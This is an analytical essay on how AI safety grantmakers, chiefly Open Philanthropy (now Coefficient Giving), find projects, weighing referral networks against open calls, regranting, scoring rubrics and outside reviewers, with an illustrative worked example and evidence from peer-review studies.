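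Staff assessed every application and shortlisted 101, or about one in eight. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. The project funded 60, about 7% of the applications and more than half of the shortlist.

These numbers strongly suggest that more than a small circle of people wants money for alignment research. Institutions averaged fewer than two applications each, so a handful of large safety groups can't have supplied most of them. A small team of grantmakers is unlikely to know the relevant researchers at all 466 institutions. The winning projects also covered subjects such as economics, mathematics and cognitive science, where Open Philanthropy's AI staff probably have fewer contacts than in machine learning.

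But it is hard to tell from an institution's name whether its researchers belong to existing networks. UK AISI highlighted three of the winning projects. One is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in AI. Another is led by economists at Yale and MIT. The third is from the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are trying to make AI training more predictable. Ganguli had supervised or co-supervised two of Open Philanthropy's AI Fellows, so he was connected to its staff through them, if not directly. The economists look more like newcomers, but they might also have met someone from the field before applying.

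The comparison also can't show how Open Philanthropy's own calls performed. Its 2025 call may have attracted as many applicants from as many places. Some people may have applied to both calls, especially if Open Philanthropy had turned them down that spring. The two calls had different topics, and a government programme may be more familiar or acceptable to a university than a private funder with strong views about AI. The number of applications also doesn't show how many good projects Open Philanthropy missed. Sixty proposals satisfied the Alignment Project's reviewers, but Open Philanthropy's staff might already have known about some of them or judged them differently.

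### Gaps in the public data

Funders have a good reason not to name rejected applicants, who might be embarrassed or have trouble raising money elsewhere. Publishing application totals doesn't raise the same problem. The Future of Life Institute published them in 2015, and Open Philanthropy did so for four years of its fellowship.

Even for successful projects, the route to funding is usually not public. The grants list that Open Philanthropy kept before its renaming showed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not how the staff had found it. Some individual grant pages mention a call, as Redwood's does, but others don't explain how the project reached the staff. For example, the list included $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research". This could be an award from an open call, new support for Greg Durrett, who was at the university when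 he won a grant through the 2021 call, or money for somebody the staff approached.

Comparing different years doesn't solve the problem, because the technical team's budget and staff were growing, and so was interest in AI safety. If the team funded more newcomers in 2025, the open call might be responsible, but a team with three times as much money would probably have funded more newcomers anyway.

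A fairer comparison would use grants made in the same year. If 60% of the grants from the 2025 call went to first-time grantees, against 20% of the team's other grants (both figures are invented), that would be good evidence that the call had reached different people. Coefficient Giving could calculate the real percentages from its own records without naming anyone.

Finding out who stayed in the field would take longer, but the 2015 call was a natural place to start. About eight of the winning projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed, and its staff checked on them. To learn what difference the money made, they would also have needed to follow the unfunded teams ranked just below those eight.

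## Does finding grants through networks reward insiders?

Critics of Open Philanthropy have long complained that it funds people its staff already know. The complaint comes in several versions, but most of them rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Knowing the staff, or people the staff trust, raises the chance that they will consider a project.
2. Who has such contacts depends on where people live, where they studied and whom they socialise with, as well as on how good their work is.
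3. The staff therefore miss strong projects.
4. Open Philanthropy is so large that other funders don't make up for what it misses.

If all four are true, the field has a narrower range of people and ideas than it could have. Someone could accept the first two and still reject the conclusion, for example if they think good researchers nearly always get to know the staff eventually.

### The critics

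Around the start of 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum invited criticism of Open Philanthropy. It listed technical alignment organisations that had received substantial funding in the previous two years, all of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. The author inferred that "strong or intimate connections" with Open Philanthropy's employees greatly improved a group's chances and seemed "almost necessary". The author blamed the structure more than any individual, and argued that progress on alignment is so hard to judge that grantmakers end up trusting people close to them. The author also objected that one grantmaker can block a project that a respected researcher values highly.

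Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, made a different complaint in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He thought Dustin Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, a project had to pose an *obviously* low risk to the donor's reputation, because the staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

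If Habryka is right, even the staff don't have enough access to the donor whose grants they recommend. This probably hurts unfamiliar groups most, since they take longer to explain to a busy donor.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quoted Moskovitz as objecting that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because energy, attention and political influence were also limited, and "more finite than capital". He also said that he couldn't know all his grantees and couldn't separate himself from responsibility for them. A donor who feels that way has a reason to prefer familiar grantees, though Moskovitz didn't draw that conclusion.

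Another participant compared Open Philanthropy to venture capital firms, who said such firms set out to back unusual projects but end up with "a bias towards insiders" because investors choose evaluators who share their taste. Habryka disagreed when someone summarised him as blaming only Good Ventures. He thought Open Philanthropy's own effect was also bad, though he was much less confident about that.

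Jason Green-Lowe criticised the grantmakers' backgrounds. He had run the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed for lack of money after Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. In June 2025 he checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures. As far as he could find, none had ever worked as a grantmaker at a traditional philanthropy. Six had worked at mainstream charities in other roles, including one who had probably spent a decade raising money.

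The census covered only people working on AI safety. By Green-Lowe's own account, one of their colleagues at Longview had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years.

Green-Lowe thought that the grantmaking teams had learned their methods mainly from each other and favoured research because most of their members had been researchers. He counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on those teams, and about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. The similar ratios fit his theory, but they would also be similar if researchers had taken an interest in AI risk earlier than political advocates did and then filled jobs in both grantmaking and governance.

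### How much contacts matter

Open Philanthropy's stated reliance on networking and referrals largely settles whether contacts help a project get considered.

The claim that connections are almost necessary for *funding* is much harder to defend. Another participant in the forum thread looked up the public grants of at least $1 million for technical safety in 2021 and 2022, and noted that the Alignment Research Center had received only $265,000, although few people had closer ties to the funder than the centre's founder, Paul Christiano. The centre may not have asked for more. The open calls also funded some professors with no obvious connection to the staff.

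Lists of well-connected grantees can also mislead because grantmakers get to know the people they fund. A group they didn't know when it applied may look like an insider two years later.

Green-Lowe's own experience is evidence about how Open Philanthropy judges projects it has already found. Its staff considered his group's project and corresponded with the group for months. In their final letter, they praised its policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than they had first thought. They turned it down mainly because they doubted its political skill and had little money for groups that lobby, which have a less favourable tax status. He may have good reason to object to that judgment.

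A project's history with the staff can even count against it, a disadvantage that strangers don't have. Luke Muehlhauser of the governance team (lukeprog on the forum) wrote that he had "specific information that makes me bearish" about some groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported.

### Who has contacts

A commenter who had spent time in Berkeley offered a more sympathetic explanation for the cluster of grants in the Bay Area. People who care about AI safety tend to move to Berkeley to be near others in the field, which can make them more productive. Those who have been around longest often lead research groups or make grants at Open Philanthropy. They work in the same offices, go to the same parties and sometimes date each other.

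If so, living near the staff is partly a sign of commitment and ability. But moving to California also takes money, a visa and a family willing to go. A talented researcher in Warsaw with two small children may be just as committed as one who moved there at 23.

There is less evidence about schooling. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI Fellows attended leading universities, but a committee that knew none of the applicants might well have chosen similar people. The funder's hiring could matter more. Muehlhauser wrote that people straight out of university or graduate school are often suitable for generalist grantmaking jobs, and that four such hires on his team had moved a lot of money within 18 months. People that young have had little time to meet anyone outside their universities and the community that hired them, though they also have fewer long-standing contacts to favour.

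A similar problem can arise when grantmakers rely on local experts. A recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund told Green-Lowe's group, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." Deferring is sensible for someone who doesn't know Washington, but it puts a policy group at a disadvantage if the people consulted have never met the group or dislike it.

Nobody seems to have measured how closely a project's contact with the staff correlates with its merit. Both sides of the argument rely on this correlation, and small changes in it can greatly change how many strong projects a funder misses.

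### A worked example

To take invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people each have a project they want a funder to support, and 100 of the projects are strong. Two hundred of these people, 20 of them with strong projects, know someone who could mention their project to the funder's staff.

The contacts refer 60% of the strong projects they know and 5% of the weak ones. Of the resulting 21 referrals, 12 (57%) are strong and 9 are weak.

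Suppose the funder runs an open call instead and all 1,000 projects enter. The staff read every expression of interest and pass 60% of the strong projects and 10% of the weak ones. That leaves 60 strong projects and 90 weak ones, so 40% of the 150 are strong.

The grantmakers who use referrals would probably think their method works well, because more than half of the projects that reach them are strong, compared with 10% of all projects. They would have no way of noticing the 88 strong projects that nobody mentioned to them.

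The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Strong projects found by referral | Strong projects found by open call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 21 | 60 of 150 |
| 70 of the 200 projects with contacts are strong | 42 of about 49 | 60 of 150 |
| Only 20 strong and 180 weak projects enter the call | 12 of 21 | 12 of 30 |
| Readers pass 5% of weak projects, as contacts do | 12 of 21 | 60 of 105 |
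| 1,000 more weak projects enter the call | 12 of 21 | 60 of 250 |
| Staff can investigate only 21 projects | 12 of 21 | About 8 of 21 |

If a share *c* of strong projects have a contact, and the contact refers a share *r* of those, referrals find *c* × *r* of the strong projects, here 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. If a share *e* of strong projects enter the open call, and a share *p* of those pass the readers' review, the call finds *e* × *p*, here 1 × 0.6, or 60%. The call finds more strong projects than referrals do whenever *e* × *p* is greater than *c* × *r*.

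The most important assumption is that having a contact is unrelated to merit. In the example, 20% of both strong and weak projects have one. If 70% of strong projects had a contact, referrals would find 42 of them, and the open call's advantage would shrink to 18. Defenders of networks are in effect claiming that *c* is high.

The assumption that everyone enters the open call is also optimistic, because busy people ignore announcements and some people never see them. Still, the call matches referrals even if only a fifth of the strong projects enter.

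Limited staff time can reverse the result. If the funder can investigate only 21 projects and picks them at random from the 150 that pass, it will find about eight strong ones, fewer than the 12 it would get from referrals. It would need to investigate 30 to find 12. A funder with very few staff may therefore do better with referrals, even though they miss most of the good projects. As it hires more people, it soon runs out of referrals to investigate, and the case for an open call strengthens.

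Reading the short forms takes a fairly small part of the time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 forms take about 167 hours. If each investigation takes 20 hours, 150 of them take 3,000 hours. The call then takes about 53 hours per strong project found, compared with 35 for referrals. The extra time is probably worth spending in a field with a lot of money and few good projects, but that depends on how much good a strong project does.

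The example also treats all strong projects as equally valuable, which is unrealistic for hits-based giving. If one project is worth more than all the others, the funder mostly needs to find that one. If exceptional projects are no better connected than ordinary ones, the funder would have a 12% chance of finding it by referral and a 60% chance by open call. Referrals would do far better if everyone in the field was already talking about the project.

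### Could the staff find what they miss?

A few months before the 2025 technical call, Favaloro wrote that his colleagues at Open Philanthropy had tried to collect information on what they were missing, and were somewhat surprised by how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. This is the most direct reply to the critics, because it concerns strong projects that the usual search had missed.

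He didn't explain how they had looked. If they mostly asked people they knew, they would have found little even if there was more to find. In the worked example, contacts know 20 strong projects and have already referred 12, so asking them again could turn up at most eight more and none of the 80 they don't know.

A better check would use a list compiled independently by someone else. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population similarly, by marking some of the animals and counting how many of a second catch have marks. In the example, an open call finds 60 strong projects, and contacts would have referred about seven of them. That is about 12%, which is the true share that referrals find. Coefficient Giving could try this with the 60 projects in the first round of the British government's Alignment Project, by checking how many its staff had heard of before the winners were announced.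 The estimate would be too high if well-known researchers were also more likely to win there.

The term "shovel-ready" also excludes many potential projects. A professor who doesn't expect anyone to pay for safety research won't have a team and budget ready, but she might have both within three months of seeing a call for proposals. The technical team's giving more than tripled in 2025, when it hired more staff and ran its call. That growth is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of good projects, unless the staff lowered their standards or the field grew very quickly.

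Critics often point to good projects that Open Philanthropy rejected. Muehlhauser replied to some of them in November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that staff decline the vast majority of opportunities they come across, for many different reasons, and that most of the outside guesses he had seen about those reasons were wrong. Often staff think a project is good but that another funder would suit it better, or they have other priorities that quarter.

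This warning against reading too much into a rejection is reasonable, but people guess at the reasons partly because the staff rarely give detailed ones. An applicant who hears only "no" can't easily tell whether the idea was poor or the staff were too busy that quarter.

Muehlhauser and Habryka also disagreed about the gap in AI policy work aimed at American conservatives. Muehlhauser said the governance team had searched for such projects for years and found only a few that met its standard, although millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available. Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some of this work, but the staff could recommend it to other funders. Habryka answered that the team never met most of the people who could do the work well, partly because of Open Philanthropy's earlier choices.

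A long search with few results would fit either view, so it is hard to say who was right. Muehlhauser replied by asking Habryka to send such people to the governance team's open call. That was a good answer at the time, but the call closed in January 2026.

### Whether other funders fill the gap

Coefficient Giving probably gave more than six times as much in AI safety grants in 2025 as the next largest funder. Its staff don't claim that other funders can easily replace it. Muehlhauser has written that money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's, and has said he hopes for several funders on the scale of Good Ventures.

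Open Philanthropy's staff pass projects on to other donors. In the year before Muehlhauser's 2024 post, they helped move tens of millions of dollars from funders other than Good Ventures to groups working on catastrophic risks. Some of the money went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting. But the other funders turned down most of the recommendations they received.

This arrangement helps projects that the staff know about but can't fund themselves. The argument about networks is about projects the staff have never heard of, and the arrangement doesn't help those.

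Habryka estimated in the same discussion that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this wasn't true, particularly for his own team. They disagreed partly about how much credit Open Philanthropy deserved for grants that other donors might have made anyway. Other donors have given more since then, though mostly to global health.

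To catch projects that Open Philanthropy misses, other funders also need to look for them in a different way. Green-Lowe's census suggests that the five largest institutional funders draw their grantmakers from the same community. A researcher unknown to one of them is likely to be unknown to the rest, so having five funders may make that researcher only slightly more likely to be found than having one.

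The Alignment Project is a better example of a separate route, since a government runs it and hundreds of institutions applied. Small projects also have more funding options than large ones. A new group that needs $2 million a year and doesn't want to work for a government probably has the hardest time finding funding.

Money from new donors could soon weaken the critics' argument that finding grants through networks rewards insiders, provided that the donors don't all ask the same few advisors where to give it. *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation between Habryka and Austin Chen, includes a prediction of a "huge torrent of funding".

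Even if all four premises hold, it is hard to tell how much narrower the field has become. Muehlhauser pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI poses such a risk at all. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't require grantees to agree with it, but weaker evidence of variety, because people who disagree can still have the same training and use the same methods.

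### Reviewers who know the applicants

Public science funders have faced a similar problem for decades, and researchers can study them more easily because they keep records of rejected applications.

The most useful study is *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), a working draft by the economist Danielle Li about the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that assessed them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

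Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members served for four years and had more influence than temporary members, who had similar qualifications.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research when they applied, and published it whether or not they won, so she matched application titles to the applicants' later papers and used publications and citations as a measure of quality.

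Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. So reviewers favoured work close to their own, but they were also better at telling good work from bad in their own areas. Li estimated that if committees treated these applicants like unrelated ones, losing both the bias and the knowledge, the quality of funded research would fall by 2–3%.

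In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) described the balance more cautiously, writing that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. She concluded that policies that seek impartial reviewers may lead to worse funding decisions.

Defenders of Open Philanthropy's approach can fairly cite this study as a reason to use knowledgeable technical advisors, but it doesn't support finding projects through them. Every scientist in Li's data had applied, and a committee had assessed every application, including those from people whom no reviewer had ever cited. With referrals, a project that nobody knows gets no assessment. The relationships Li measured were also intellectual, based on citations, and these are very different from personal relationships such as sharing a house.

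Li saw costs that her estimates did not include. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she worried that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looked "clubby". She also told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that people who expect bias put less effort into their research and applications. This could help explain why Favaloro's colleagues found so few projects ready to fund, since people outside the network may never have prepared any.

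*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) cites several other studies that looked at closer ties and found that reviewers of grants and promotions favoured their collaborators and co-workers. Applicants to Sweden's medical research council who were affiliated with a reviewer received scores about 15% higher.

*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) cites research by Gallo and colleagues on 1,044 reviewers, in which those who considered themselves more expert tended to give harsher assessments. The 2020 paper's own, much smaller sample of reviewers showed only a marginal difference. Knowing the applicant may well have the opposite effect to knowing the field, and a technical advisor in AI safety often knows both.

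### Open calls

An open call, which lets anyone apply, can help projects that lack a contact, as the worked example shows, but only if the staff have time to investigate the applications and the call covers the right subjects. A single call also helps only projects that are ready to apply that month.

Staff can't expect to rank the best applications very precisely. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reviews the evidence on grant competitions and finds that peer review may separate good proposals from flawed ones but is less able to tell the best ones apart. The best rejected proposals do about as well as the accepted ones on measures such as citations. The paper also lists studies in which reviewers favoured conventional ideas, or applicants from their own fields, so opening a competition to everyone doesn't remove those biases.

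Some people have therefore proposed a lottery among all applications that pass a basic check, as the American Economic Association mentions. This would stop contacts from influencing the final choice, but it would also discard what staff know about the applicants, which Li's results suggest has some value. A funder with as much money as Coefficient Giving could avoid much of the problem by funding more of the applications that pass.

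### Regranting

*Regranting* means giving a budget to several outside people who each choose grants themselves. The forum thread recommended it as a way to rely less on the few people Open Philanthropy's staff know best.

The largest trial of regranting in this community was at the Future Fund, the charitable fund that collapsed along with FTX. The fund's reason, given in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, was that "large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities". The program began with 21 regrantors, whose budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars.

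The fund also ran an open call and let its staff look for grants to make, so its interim figures allow a rare comparison of different funding routes at one organisation.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | About $31M | About $185,000 |
| Open call, with over 1,700 applications | 69 | About $26M | About $377,000 |
| Staff | 25 | About $73M | About $2.9M |

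Regrantors made far more grants than the staff did, and much smaller ones. They may have reached people the staff would never have met, or whose grants would have been too small to be worth the staff's time. The figures don't measure how good the grants were, and the fund collapsed too soon for anyone to learn much from tracking the grants.

Another participant in the forum thread suspected that regrantors would by default be the people who were already receiving grants. This would matter if those people all knew the same projects. In the worked example, five regrantors who each knew a different 200 projects would cover all 1,000. If they chose as well as the contacts in the example, they would pick 105 projects, 60 of them strong. That is as many strong projects as the open call found, with far fewer weak ones. If all five knew the same 200 projects, they could find at most 20 strong ones.

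A funder that wants to try regranting should therefore choose people who know different parts of the field, even if it knows them less well. Five alignment researchers from Berkeley would probably add less than one each from Berkeley, Bangalore and Berlin.

### Written scoring criteria

Green-Lowe mainly proposed that funders publish their criteria, assign points to each, and score every application. He had helped run competitions like this for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Independent judges scored the applications against detailed descriptions, and the organisers averaged and published the scores, so applicants could see why they had lost.

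Under Green-Lowe's proposal, a grantmaker who disagreed with a project's score could overrule it after writing down why. This answers much of Karnofsky's worry that averaging removes unusual ideas, because a grantmaker who believed in a low-scoring project could still fund it. Green-Lowe estimated that about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance giving, or at least $600,000 a year, would pay for a couple of people to design the scoring criteria and explain them to applicants.

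One grantmaker objected that applicants would try to earn points without serving the purpose behind them, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with junior congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also award points for the quality of meetings.

A more serious difficulty is that the results of AI governance projects are harder to measure than those of shelters, which can count the people sleeping in their beds. Green-Lowe himself argued that nobody can tell which AI governance projects have succeeded, because their effects are distant and uncertain. Scoring these projects precisely on the wrong measure may be worse than making an honest guess about their value.

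Scoring applications also doesn't necessarily favour outsiders. A rubric that gave ten points for a track record and ten for an established institution would help the people the governance team already preferred. The Long-Term Future Fund has scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, but its grantmakers had no shared criteria for choosing a number, so the scores mainly reflected each grantmaker's opinion.

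Some evidence supports relying less on staff judgment. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* examines a training programme at the National Institutes of Health where staff could depart from the reviewers' ranking. Peer review was better than staff discretion at predicting which trainees would do good science and later become independent researchers. This weighs somewhat against Karnofsky's preference for trusting program officers, although biomedical trainees are probably easier to compare than AI safety projects.

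Written criteria would most help applicants who got a decision. They would make favouritism harder to hide, and Green-Lowe would have learned from them what his group lacked. But they can't help Open Philanthropy find a project that nobody has mentioned to it.

### Outside reviewers

A funder could also send proposals to people with no connection to the applicant or the funder's staff. This would deal with the conflicts of interest that arise when advisors judge their friends, but reviewers without connections know less about the work, as Li found.

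*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) describes how strict conflict-of-interest rules can backfire in specialised fields. The best-qualified reviewers have often worked with the likely applicants, so the rules lead panels to use people who know the subject less well. Those reviewers rely more on surface signals, such as polished writing and institutional prestige. An unknown researcher could easily do worse with them than with an expert who had a few friends among the other applicants.

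As a compromise, the Swiss National Science Foundation lets applicants propose reviewers who have no obvious conflict of interest, according to *Geographic and Gender Bias in Peer Review of Applications* by Martins, Delavy and colleagues. Each application gets three reviews on average, typically including one from a person the applicant suggested. *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications*, a related study of the same foundation, found that scores differed depending on who had nominated the reviewer, and that the difference changed little after controlling for other factors. A funder would need to allow for this when reading a review from someone the applicant had suggested.

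Something similar could work well for AI safety. An applicant with no contacts at Coefficient Giving could name a researcher who knows their work, and a grantmaker could call that researcher. This would give the applicant some of the benefit of a referral. Staff could choose a second reviewer to check whether the praise was deserved.
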